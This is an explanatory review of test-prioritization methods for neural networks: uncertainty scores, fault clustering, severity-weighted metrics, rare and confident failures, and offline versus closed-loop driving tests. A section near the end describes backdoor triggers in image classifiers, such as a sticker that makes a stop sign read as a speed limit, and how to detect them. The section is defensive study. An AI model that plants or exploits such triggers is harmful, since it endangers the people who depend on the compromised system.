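There is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues made this mistake, and none of the other possible causes has enough support to settle the dispute. Running DSA on the same networks with the predicted class, several layers and both measures would narrow down the cause. Until then, the top probability or the margin is a safer default, and a tester who wants to use DSA should first try it on labelled data from the same task.

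### Mispredictions of unequal importance

These comparisons support ranking images, film reviews and code by uncertainty to find more mispredictions per label than random choice would, but they don't measure how severe the mispredictions are. In vulnerability detection, for example, a missed security flaw could let an attacker in, while a false alarm about harmless code mostly wastes an analyst's time. Both count as one misprediction, so the 95 failures that DeepEST found could include fewer missed flaws than the 77 that random sampling found.

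The totals also don't show whether a method finds rare kinds of failure. The clone detector that was right on 99% of the pairs got about 4,150 wrong. Finding 80 of these with 200 labels, rather than two, is a large improvement, but all 80 could be variations of the same common mistake.

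## Many mispredictions or many distinct faults

A developer learns little more from eighty variations of one mistake than from a few. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a camera system that checks who is sitting in a car. If its network misreads child seats with a bag on them, it will fail on most photographs of such seats, and the number of failures will depend mainly on how many of these photographs the test set contains. All of these failures have the same remedy, such as retraining the network on more pictures of child seats with objects in them.

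Failures come in groups like this because a network tends to treat similar inputs alike. If mud on the lens makes it misread a stop sign in one frame, it will probably misread the next frame too. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two test sets of the same size. In one, 70% of the inputs are mispredictions, but several are nearly identical. In the other, only 40% are mispredictions, but each has a different cause, so this set is more useful to the developer.

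To compare methods on this basis, researchers have to approximate the number of faults, usually by counting pairs of labels or clusters of similar inputs.

### Counting pairs of labels

The simpler approach treats each combination of a true label and an incorrect predicted label as one type of fault. Misclassifying "stop" as "speed limit 50" is one type, and misclassifying "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 80" is another. With K classes there are K × (K − 1) types, so ten classes allow 90. This count has no settings to adjust, and a confusion that happens once counts as much as one that happens 200 times.

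However, label pairs don't correspond well to causes. Mud and an overhanging branch might both make the network read "stop" as "speed limit 50", which counts as one type, while mud alone could cause dozens of different confusions, each counted as a separate type. A task with two classes, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, has only two types, so the count is almost useless there.

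*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* used label pairs to evaluate its own method, which ranks adversarial images by how many mutated models change their prediction. Across 24 test conditions, the method's test-relative coverage of failures averaged 0.91, compared with 0.61 for DSA. DSA did better on variety, averaging 0.75 against the new method's 0.50 on a scale where 1 means finding new failure types as fast as possible. The Gini score averaged 0.58 on the same scale and beat the new method in 17 of the 24 conditions. These results are weak evidence about the methods themselves, because random selection also reached 0.89 on failure coverage and a few of the published scores are above 1, which should be impossible. They still illustrate that a method can find more failures but fewer kinds of failure.

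### Counting clusters

The more common approach groups mispredicted inputs that resemble each other and counts the groups. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) does this for images in five steps:

1. Collect the images that the network gets wrong and run them through VGG-16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs. This gives 512 numbers for each image, which describe features such as shapes and colours.
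2. Add the true and the predicted class to these numbers, so that images the network confuses in the same way are closer together.
3. Reduce the 514 numbers to a few with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep each image near its closest neighbours. Clusters are hard to find among hundreds of dimensions because the data is so thinly spread.
4. Run a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and leaves images in sparse regions unassigned.
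5. Count the clusters. A test set reveals a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster.

Clustering the mispredicted inputs produced between 85 and 187 clusters on six combinations of dataset and network. For example, one classifier of small photographs misclassified 2,880 training and test images, which formed 187 clusters of about 15 images each. The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. The researchers chose settings that gave compact, well-separated clusters, but the errors in a compact cluster don't necessarily share a single cause.

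To check this, they retrained two classifiers on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15%. They repeated this for the ten largest clusters of each classifier. Accuracy on the held-out images, which had been zero by definition, rose to 67% for one classifier and 69% for the other. On the other clusters it rose to only 28% and 30%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same check in 2026 on three randomly chosen clusters from each of four datasets. Average accuracy rose to between 67% and 87% on the cluster used for retraining and to between 16% and 32% on the others. They conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, but training on any group of similar images should help most with images like them, whether or not the original mistakes had one cause. The smaller gains on other clusters also suggest that some causes overlap. The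 results support the weaker claim that clusters are a reasonable approximation of faults, at least when they are large enough to split for retraining.

### Searching for variety

If many mispredictions repeat the same fault, a tester might do better by choosing inputs that differ from each other. The 2021 study tested this idea with geometric diversity. It puts the VGG-16 features of the chosen images into a matrix V, with one row for each image, and computes

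GD = det(V Vᵀ)

The score is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first image's, the score falls to 0.36. Two identical images score 0.

The researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. In four combinations of dataset and network, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of clusters found was between 0.25 and 0.39. For neuron coverage, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 and was seldom statistically significant. A correlation of 0.3 is weak and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Part of the correlation with diversity may also result from the method, because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to form the clusters.

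Aghababaeyan and colleagues, largely the same group, then built DeepGD, which selects test images for both uncertainty and diversity. It starts with 700 random sets of the required size and improves them over 300 generations with a genetic algorithm. In each generation, it combines parts of different sets and replaces some images that are neither uncertain nor very different from the rest. It then picks, from the final sets, the one with the best compromise between average Gini score and geometric diversity.

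The table shows the share of faults that each method found, averaged over six combinations of dataset and network. This share is calculated in the same way as test-relative coverage, but counts clusters instead of failures.

| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| DSA | 30.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Gini | 42.3% | 53.7% | 67.8% |
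| Top probability | 44.2% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepGD | 47.3% | 58.2% | 72.0% |

DeepGD came first or tied for first in every case, but it beat the top probability by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and it has the same built-in advantage from VGG-16. Most of the gain over random choice came from uncertainty alone. On these images, uncertainty scores found more failures and many more kinds of failure than random choice did. With 100 labels on the classifier with 187 clusters, the Gini score found 54 clusters and random choice found about 14.

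### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues measured both mispredictions and clusters for 15 methods on 13 networks. It has 30 settings, each pairing a network with a test set, and budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. Five of the methods work only for classifiers, which leaves 1,640 scenarios. The data consists of handwritten digits, road images for predicting steering angles, reviews, and Android apps to be classified as malware or harmless. Zhang and colleagues shifted the data distribution in 17 settings, for example by adding corrupted inputs or more recent apps, but this made little difference to which methods did best.

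Over the 22 classification settings, DSA found an average of 105 mispredictions in 10.2 clusters, the Gini score found 59 in 6.9, and random choice found about 16 in 2.7. DSA found nearly seven times as many mispredictions as random choice but fewer than four times as many clusters. The published averages for random choice are 22 mispredictions and 4.0 clusters, but these include eight steering settings where DSA and the Gini score can't be used.

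These averages hide large differences between types of data. Each cell in the next table shows the average number of mispredictions, followed by the number of clusters. The average budget is 125 labels.

| Data | Settings | Random choice | Gini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7 | 14 / 3.0 | 70 / 12.0 | 86 / 11.8 |
| Android apps | 7 | 5 / 1.7 | 43 / 6.8 | 113 / 17.5 |
| Reviews | 8 | 26 / 3.5 | 64 / 2.7 | 116 / 2.3 |

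On digits and apps, both scores found far more clusters than random choice. On reviews, they found more mispredictions than random choice but slightly fewer clusters. DSA also found more mispredictions but fewer clusters in one of the digit settings, where half the images were adversarial. Every image it picked was a misprediction, 125 on average, but they formed only 6.8 clusters, while random choice found 61 mispredictions in 11.3 clusters. The unresolved dispute about DSA's results applies to its cluster counts too, since they come from the same selections.

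For steering angles, neuron coverage did best, with an average of 66 mispredictions and 11.9 clusters, compared with 38 and 7.5 for random choice. Over all 30 settings, selecting for geometric diversity alone found 21.8 mispredictions in 3.95 clusters, almost exactly the same as random choice. The weak correlation from 2021 didn't lead to a useful selection method.

However, the most diverse sets were nearly as good as random ones for estimating accuracy. In the classification settings, estimates were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points with random selection, 2.2 with geometric diversity, 35.9 with the Gini score and 73.1 with DSA. DeepEST, which is designed to estimate accuracy, was off by 22.7 points, but Zhang and colleagues seem to have used the plain accuracy on the selected inputs, without DeepEST's usual correction for choosing risky inputs more often.

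### More failures but no more clusters

The most direct evidence on whether these methods mainly find the same failures sooner comes from a further test with larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues used each method to select between 500 and 1,000 reviews for one of the networks that judge film reviews. The table gives averages over six budgets.

| Method | Mispredictions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 109 | 2.8 |
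| Gini | 356 | 2.3 |
| DSA | 610 | 2.7 |
| DAT | 193 | 16.7 |

DSA found more than five times as many mispredictions as random choice, and the Gini score found more than three times as many, but neither found more clusters. If each cluster represents one fault, a developer who used either method would have many more examples of the same few faults.

DAT (distribution-aware test selection) found fewer mispredictions but far more clusters. It separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, then picks the most uncertain of the familiar inputs and a random sample of the unfamiliar ones. The random sample could make the failures more varied because it isn't limited to inputs near the boundary between classes. But DAT's advantage didn't extend to other data. With the smaller budgets, it averaged 7.1 clusters on reviews but only 2.6 on digits, where the Gini score found 12.0.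 Nobody has shown by retraining that the 16.7 clusters are separate faults rather than scattered mispredictions that the clustering algorithm split into small groups.

### How reliable the count is

Comparing the Gini score with entropy provides a check on the benchmark's cluster counts. With two classes, both measures rank inputs in the same order, so they select the same reviews and should reveal the same faults. Their misprediction counts on the reviews are identical, but their cluster counts often differ. For one network, both found an average of 59.75 mispredictions, which formed 2.75 clusters for the Gini score and 4.0 for entropy.

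If Zhang and colleagues had compared the selections with one fixed set of clusters, the counts would have matched. They probably clustered each selection separately, and UMAP, which uses random numbers, could then have produced different clusters from the same reviews. Whatever the reason, a difference of about one cluster can be noise. The large-budget figures for random choice, Gini and DSA (2.3 to 2.8) are therefore too close to rank these three methods, but noise of this size can't explain DAT's much higher figure of 16.7.

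Another problem is that the cluster count can fall when more reviews are labelled. With budgets of 50 to 200 labels, random selection found 18 mispredictions in 3.75 clusters for the same review network. With 500 to 1,000 labels, it found 109 mispredictions but only 2.8 clusters. Labelling more reviews can't remove faults that a smaller sample would reveal, so a reliable count shouldn't fall. The drop may occur because an algorithm that looks for dense regions can merge two groups when new points fill the gap between them.

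The clusters of reviews may also be very broad. A model can misjudge a review in only two ways, by calling a positive one negative or a negative one positive, and DSA's mispredictions formed an average of 2.0 clusters in five of the eight review settings. If the clusters mostly reflect these two kinds of mistake, they would group errors caused by sarcasm with errors caused by mixed opinions, for example, and the count would stay near two however many causes a method uncovered.

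Some of the published counts must also be wrong. In one setting with Android apps, random choice found an average of 0.25 mispredictions but 4.25 clusters, although each cluster must contain at least one misprediction. In a steering setting, one method has a negative number of clusters. Two review settings have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods, even though their misprediction counts differ. These errors affect only a few settings and not the large-budget test, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences in the averages.

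The reviews are therefore good evidence that prioritization can find many more mispredictions without finding more clusters, but weaker evidence that the extra mispredictions have no new causes. On digits and apps, the increases in clusters are much larger than the noise, so it would be wrong to conclude that prioritization only ever finds the same faults sooner.

### Faults too rare to form a cluster

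In the road-sign example, only three of the 500 failures are stop signs that the network classifies as speed-limit signs. Counting label pairs would detect this error even if it happened once, but clustering could miss it. DBSCAN, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, starts a cluster only where enough points lie within a set distance of each other. It will normally either add one or two unusual failures to a neighbouring cluster or treat them as noise.

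The 2021 study left between 3% and 9% of the mispredicted test images unassigned, depending on the dataset and network, and deleted them from all later experiments. The evaluation of DeepGD used the same fault counts. In both studies, a method that was unusually good at finding isolated failures would have scored no higher for finding them.

Attaoui and colleagues measured how well clustering detects less common causes of failure. They took images that six networks for cars handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by adding blur, darkness or a hand in front of the driver's face, so they knew the cause of each failure. They then mixed the causes in varying proportions and checked whether each cause had a cluster in which it accounted for at least 90% of the images. They called a cause infrequent if its share of the failing images was below the median of 18%.

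The combination of techniques that Zhang and colleagues later adopted for images found 98% of the frequent causes but only 71% of the infrequent ones. Using VGG-16 to extract the features raised these figures to 100% and 85%. Three combinations based on k-means, an algorithm that assigns every image to a cluster, found only 34–51% of the infrequent causes.

Even the infrequent causes in this experiment were fairly common compared with the misread stop signs. For classifiers, Attaoui and colleagues included more images of each cause than the network had classes. For other networks, they included at least three images of each cause. They found that clusters became less pure as a cause became rarer, so results would probably be worse than 71% for faults with only one or two examples.

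In an earlier user study by the same group, analysts could identify a cluster's cause from five randomly chosen images. A tester who wants to understand the failures could do the same, then look at each unassigned failure individually. If the road-sign company found 120 failures with its 200 labels and about 6% of those failures remained unassigned, as in the 2021 study, this would add only about seven images. But it helps with the misread stop signs only if the ranking has put them among the 200 labelled images.

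## Rare, severe and confident failures

People often call the failures they most want to find "dangerous edge cases", which conflates three separate properties. A failure may be rare, it may do serious harm, and the network may give its wrong answer a high probability. The table describes four failures of road-sign networks, three with only one of these properties each and one with all three.

| Failure | Images in 10,000 | Harm | Probability of the wrong answer |
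|---|---|---|---|
| A dented "60" sign read as "50" | 1 | Slight | 0.45 |
| No-entry signs read as speed limits in heavy rain | 150 | Serious | 0.45 |
| "No parking" read as "no stopping" while the car drives past | 150 | Slight | 0.99 |
| Half-hidden stop signs read as speed limits | 3 | Serious | 0.99 |

Ranking by uncertainty doesn't account for harm. It should still reveal the no-entry failures early, because there are many of them and the network is uncertain about each one, but it would probably miss the stop-sign failures.

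The literature sometimes uses one word for both severity and confidence. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which studies a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages, uses "severe" both for hate speech that passes as harmless and for mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence.

### Harm and the score

APFD hardly changes when a ranking puts the few dangerous failures last. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 500 failures, five of them dangerous. A perfect ranking puts the failures in the first 500 places, in any order, and scores 0.975. If the dangerous failures move from ranks 496–500 to the last five places in the pool, the sum of the failures' ranks rises by 5 × 9,500 = 47,500. APFD falls by only 47,500 / (10,000 × 500) = 0.0095, to 0.9655, which is still a very high score.

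Ordinary software testing has a remedy for this. In their 2001 paper, Elbaum and colleagues proposed a cost-weighted version, APFD_C, which gives every test a cost and every fault a severity f. If all labels cost the same, the formula simplifies to

APFD_C = 1 − (f₁r₁ + … + f_m r_m) / (n × (f₁ + … + f_m)) + 1 / (2n)

When all severities are equal, this is the usual APFD. The next table gives ordinary failures a severity of 1 and dangerous ones a severity of 10 or 100. The ordinary failures fill the remaining places at the top of the ranking.

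| Ranks of the five dangerous failures | APFD | APFD_C, severity 10 | APFD_C, severity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| 496–500 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| 9,996–10,000 | 0.966 | 0.886 | 0.485 |

The ranking that puts the dangerous failures last still scores fairly well with a severity of 10, but with a severity of 100 it does slightly worse than a random order, which averages 0.5. How good the ranking is therefore depends on how many confused speed limits someone considers as bad as one missed stop sign, and there is no neutral way to choose that number.

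Like APFD, APFD_C scores the whole ranking. A tester who can label only 200 images finds no dangerous failures if they are at ranks 496–500, yet that ranking scores 0.963. Adding up the severities of the failures among the first 200 images would show directly that the tester misses them. Neither measure is standard for neural networks, and the survey by Hu and colleagues defines the task without a term for harm.

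### Estimating harm before labelling

Researchers can compute a weighted score afterwards on a labelled dataset, but a tester who wants the ranking itself to reflect harm has to estimate that harm in advance. In ordinary software, the developer may know that one test checks payments and another checks the colour of a button. With a classifier, the harm depends on the true class as well as the predicted one. Reading a sign as "speed limit 50" is dangerous if it is a stop sign but minor if the real limit is 60, and the tester needs the label to know which it is.

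The predicted class can still narrow the search. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) ask the system's designer to name a critical class, one that is harmful to predict by mistake. They then search only the inputs that the model puts in that class. For the road-sign company, this could be speed limits, because the car doesn't stop when the model predicts a speed limit. But if half of the images show speed limits, about 5,000 candidates remain.

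A tester could also weight each possible mistake by its harm. The expected harm of a prediction is the sum, over all the other classes, of the class's probability times the harm if that class is the true one. Suppose reading a stop sign as a speed limit has a harm of 100 and confusing two speed limits has a harm of 1. The network predicts "speed limit 50" for all three of these images.

| Image | Speed limit 50 | Speed limit 80 | Stop | Expected harm |
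|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.03 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Ranking by uncertainty gives the order A, B, C, while ranking by expected harm puts B first because the network gives it a 2% chance of being a stop sign. If C is really a half-hidden stop sign, both rankings still put it last. Weighting by harm helps only when the network gives the true class a noticeable probability, so it can't move a severe failure up the ranking when the network is confident in its wrong answer.

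### Rarity and the base rate

Rare failures are a problem even for a score that works well. For example, a score might flag 80% of failures and 10% of correct outputs in pools of a million inputs with different failure rates.

| Base rate | Failures flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that fail | Labels per failure found | Labels per failure, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
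| 5% | 40,000 | 95,000 | 30% | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7.5% | 13 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% | 126 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% | 1,251 | 10,000 |

The score is equally good in every row, and its advantage over random choice grows slightly, from about six times to eight times, as failures become rarer. But at a base rate of 0.01%, testers who label 200 inputs would find only 0.16 failures on average, so most would find none and learn little about whether any exist.

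These figures assume that the tester labels flagged inputs in no particular order. A good ranking puts failures near the top, so the first 200 inputs should contain a higher share of failures than the flagged inputs overall. But at a base rate of 0.01%, a score that catches 80% of failures must still flag no more than about one in 12,500 correct outputs for half of the flagged inputs to be failures.

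Published evaluations rarely come near such low rates. In the classification settings that Zhang and colleagues used, the base rate ranged from 0.8%, for a network that detects malicious Android apps, to 57%, for film reviews. It was between 1% and 20% on the clean pools that Li and colleagues tested, and between 1% and 58% for the code models that Asgari and colleagues studied. Even the lowest of these rates is 77 times as high as 0.01%.

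Some of the high failure rates result from inputs that the researchers added. One digit classifier in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark misclassified 1.3% of ordinary images, but 49.9% of a pool in which half the images were adversarial. Of 26 earlier papers they surveyed, 11 used adversarial inputs, eight used corrupted ones, and only two used naturally occurring shifts. Such pools are useful for testing how a method performs on unfamiliar inputs, but they make failures much easier to find than in a mature product.

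A pool with a high base rate of failure can also contain very rare dangerous failures. In the road-sign pool, 500 of the 10,000 images are failures, and three of those are misread stop signs. If the score flags misread stop signs as reliably as other failures, the 1,350 images it flags will include an average of 2.4 of them. Labelling 200 of the flagged images at random would then reveal, on average, about 59 failures but only 0.36 misread stop signs. This is about six times as many misread stop signs as labelling 200 random images from the whole pool would reveal, but the most likely result is still to find none.

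Attenberg and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. Suppose the rate is 0.1% and a classifier is right on 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. People would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Most of the mistakes they found would be the less serious kind because harmless pages are so common.

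### Uncertain but correct, confident but wrong

Confident errors harm most ranking methods more than rare errors do, because they can make the methods perform worse than random choice. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes this problem in recent models that look for security flaws and other defects in code, where a confident prediction may trigger an automatic action without anyone checking the prediction.

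The most direct test is by Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, largely the same group that wrote the survey. They used ten image classifiers, two for each of five datasets, one of which consists of German traffic signs. For each classifier they created two sets of difficult images by changing the contrast or brightness of existing ones, or by adding blur or noise. A genetic algorithm repeated and combined these changes until an image met one of two targets:

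- The network was still right but very unsure. For most datasets, the top probability had to be at most 0.5 and the margin at most 0.01.
- The network was wrong but confident. For most datasets, the wrong class had to have a probability above 0.95.

They added one set at a time to the ordinary test images. The number of added images and each method's labelling budget both equalled 10% of the original test set. In the table, the first two results columns show test-relative coverage, and the last shows the share of the added confident failures that each method found. TestRank trains a separate model on each input's distances to labelled examples.

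| Method | Ordinary images | With correct but uncertain images added | Confident failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Gini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TestRank | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Ranking by the top probability was the best method on ordinary images, but it did worse than random choice when the pool contained many images that were uncertain yet correct. Most of the labels went to these images. A company could see something similar after a spell of fog, if its network became less confident but still read most signs correctly. PRIMA held up better, possibly because its predictions for these images didn't change much under mutation. The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural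 networks* (2025), repeats the headline figure, a fall of up to 86.85%, which is for ranking by the top probability.

The top probability and the Gini score found essentially none of the confident failures, including on both traffic-sign networks. Random choice found 9%, as expected from a budget of 10 labels for every 110 images. The result for the two scores follows almost directly from the design, because both rank confident answers low. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common confident failures are in practice.

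Only TestRank beat random choice on average, and only because it found 87% of the confident failures in one network, which reads house numbers. It averaged 6% across the other nine networks.

Both kinds of added image also reduced the benefit of retraining. Hu and colleagues chose retraining images from half of each pool and tested on the other half. Averaged across all methods, retraining raised accuracy by 2.69 percentage points with ordinary images and by 1.49 points when the pool contained confident failures, but lowered it by 0.33 points when the pool contained correct but uncertain images.

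### Searching where the model is sure

Researchers outside software testing have studied confident failures as "unknown unknowns", in contrast to "known unknowns", which a model gets wrong with low confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Because colour separates the two classes perfectly, the classifier may learn to use colour alone. It would then label every white dog as a cat with high confidence.

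Attenberg and colleagues argue that choosing the least certain inputs means looking where these failures don't occur. They instead used a game that paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. A player entered an address, saw the classifier's answer immediately and submitted the page if the answer looked wrong. Trusted reviewers then judged the page. Players earned up to 50 cents for each mistake they found, and they earned more when the classifier had been more confident.

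In an early version of the game, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. Attenberg and colleagues then split the game into two tasks, and in one of them players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless. In effect, they told players which mistakes mattered most, so the search took account of harm as well as confidence.

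They compared the game with a common quality check, a random sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages from the game and 9% of the pages in the sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes from the game, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most of the mistakes in the sample were near misses. The mistakes also seemed to form coherent groups rather than isolated cases.

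The percentages somewhat overstate the game's success rate, because players could see the classifier's answer and discard pages before submitting them. The sample's figures don't leave out any pages like this. Players also searched the whole web instead of ranking a fixed pool, so the game is closer to generating tests than to prioritizing them. But it shows that natural confident failures are common enough for people to find, which Hu and colleagues' artificial images could not show.

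Lakkaraju and colleagues do work with a fixed pool. Their method takes the inputs that the model has confidently assigned to the critical class and searches them in three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description, such as "white animal, pointed ears".
2. Label one randomly chosen input from each group.
3. Choose each further input from the group with the highest sum of two numbers, its average reward so far and a bonus for groups with few labels. A failure earns a reward of 1, less an amount for the cost of the label.

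The average gives more weight to recent labels, because each failure the search finds leaves fewer undiscovered in that group. This balances returning to groups that have produced failures against trying groups the tester knows little about.

Suppose the road-sign company's three misread stop signs are among 5,000 confident speed-limit predictions. Labelling 200 of these at random would give about a 12% chance of finding at least one. If the method makes 40 groups and all three stop signs fall in a group of 30 images with leaves in front of the sign, spreading the 200 labels evenly gives five to each group and a 43% chance. After finding one, the method would also label more images from that group.

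Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method depends on two assumptions. Confident failures must be concentrated in certain groups, and the available features must distinguish those groups, even though the model didn't use those features. If the features include nothing about leaves, the three stop signs are scattered among the other groups and the method does no better than random choice.

Later work has combined the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules and asks people to challenge each rule. In the cats and dogs example, a rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat", and most people could quickly think of an exception. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 competition in which participants searched a large public collection for images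 that leading classifiers got wrong. All of these methods use human knowledge of how the world differs from the training data, which a score computed from the network's own output can't supply.

### What distance and disagreement can recover

Automatic ranking doesn't have to rely on the network's final probabilities. A score can flag a confident answer as suspicious if the input is far from the training data or if slightly different versions of the network disagree about it.

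Li and colleagues' results on adversarial images give this reply some support, because their combination of ambiguity and atypicality beat the margin by the most on those images. However, APFD counts all failures together, so the lead doesn't show how many of the failures that moved up the ranking were confident. Part of the lead may also come from detecting altered images.

Hu and colleagues' results for DSA seem to contradict this, but they contain an anomaly. On the ordinary images of one digit classifier, DSA found about 158 of the 193 failures. After 1,000 confident failures were added to the pool, it found about 110 of those but only about 20 of the original 193. DSA compares each image with the training data, so adding images to the pool shouldn't change the score of any other image. The added failures would have taken only about 110 of the 1,000 places in the selection, too few to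 displace the roughly 138 original failures that dropped out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the new images changed the distances between the test data and the training data, but this doesn't explain how the old images could lose their ranks. An error in the calculation or an unreported step seems more likely, and until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence against distance-based scores.

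A better reason to doubt that distance solves the problem is that a network can measure an input it misclassifies as close to typical examples of the wrong class. A network that classifies animals only by colour would place a white dog among typical cats, and a half-hidden stop sign can likewise end up among typical speed limit signs. A tester might get round this by measuring distance with a different network that responds to noses and whiskers. This could also work for the stop signs if the other network has learned to tell them from speed limit signs.

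Dropout and PRIMA, which both look for disagreement, found 1% and 7% of the confident failures in Hu and colleagues' test, less than random choice did. Hu and colleagues explain that these images are far from the boundaries between classes, so small changes don't alter the prediction. A network that another company had trained on different images might help more than versions of the same network, because the tester could look for signs on which the two networks confidently disagree. None of the tested methods did this.

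A more informative experiment would use natural failures. Researchers could take an unaltered labelled pool, keep only the predictions with a probability above 0.95 and check whether ranking by distance or disagreement finds the mistakes among them sooner than random selection. A positive result would show that these scores help where uncertainty is least useful, which an APFD for the whole pool can't show.

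### Hidden triggers

An attacker can create a rare, severe and confident failure by training a backdoor into a network. *Neural Cleanse* describes backdoors as hidden patterns that have no visible effect until an input contains a particular trigger. In an example from *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023), the trigger is a single pixel with a fixed value in the lower right corner of a picture of a digit. Any picture with this pixel makes the network answer "0". On a road sign, the trigger could be a small sticker that makes the network read "stop" as a speed limit.

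The comparisons of ranking methods by Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues don't include triggered inputs, so we can only reason about how well the usual scores would rank them. Uncertainty scores should do badly if the network has learned the trigger well, because it will then give the attacker's class a high probability. Distance scores may depend on which training data the tester has. If that data includes the attacker's images, a triggered sign could look ordinary because it resembles training images with the same trigger and wrong label. It might stand out if the tester has only clean data.

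*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* proposes a more specific check. It copies part of a suspect image, pastes it into the same position in several clean images and runs the network on the results. If the copied part contains the trigger, the network should give all of these images the attacker's label. A piece of an ordinary image is much less likely to have this effect. A tester could rank suspect images by how many of the clean images change to the same label. With 20 clean images, ranking a pool of 10,000 would take 200,000 runs of the network for each position checked, which is practical for a small classifier.

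However, an attacker has a strong incentive to keep the sticker off the roads until the cars are in use. The company's 10,000 images would then contain no triggered signs, so no ranking could help testers find one.

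## Finding dangerous behaviour in driving and control systems

A self-driving car acts on a stream of images, so one wrong output seldom determines what happens. Suppose the road-sign car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and its camera takes 20 images a second, or about 72 over the last 50 metres. If the network misreads the sign in one image, its readings of the others can correct the mistake. But if an overhanging branch makes it misread all 72, the car drives past the sign without stopping. Even then, it crashes only if something is in its way.

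Small errors can also add up to a crash. A car travelling at 30 km/h, 1° off course, drifts sideways about 15 centimetres a second, so after seven seconds it is a metre from where it should be. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right would mostly cancel out. Drifting can also make the errors grow, because the camera then shows the road from the edge of the lane, a view that may be rare in the training data.

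### Offline and closed-loop testing

In offline testing, testers run the network on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the labels. The outputs don't affect which image comes next. Nearly all the comparisons of ranking methods so far used offline testing. In closed-loop, or online, testing, the network controls a car, usually in a simulator, and each decision changes the next camera image. A failure is then an event, such as a collision or the car leaving its lane.

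A simulator can detect a collision itself, so nobody has to label the result, but each run takes time, as with ordinary regression tests. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) needed up to 20–30 minutes to run one scenario on a fast desktop computer. A useful ranking of driving tests therefore has to predict, before the runs, which ones will end badly. Offline errors are an obvious candidate predictor because they are easy to measure.

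### Do offline errors predict unsafe driving?

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop testing of three networks that steer a car from camera images, using 90 simulated scenarios that varied the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. Offline, they compared each network's steering angles with those the simulator computed from the road's path, and counted an average error of 2.5° or more as a failure. In the closed loop, the network steered the car, and they counted a run as unsafe if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. They chose 2.5° because a car this far off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react.

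| Network | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs with a large offline error | Safe runs | Safe runs with a large offline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 14 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 224 | 74 | 46 | 2 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 unsafe runs. In one of them, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Of the 76 runs with large offline errors, 74 were unsafe. But 83% of all runs were unsafe, so even 76 runs picked at random would already have included about 63 unsafe ones.

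Ul Haq and colleagues knew the correct steering angles, but test prioritization has to estimate errors without labels. Even a ranking score that identified every scenario with a large average error would have missed two thirds of the unsafe runs.

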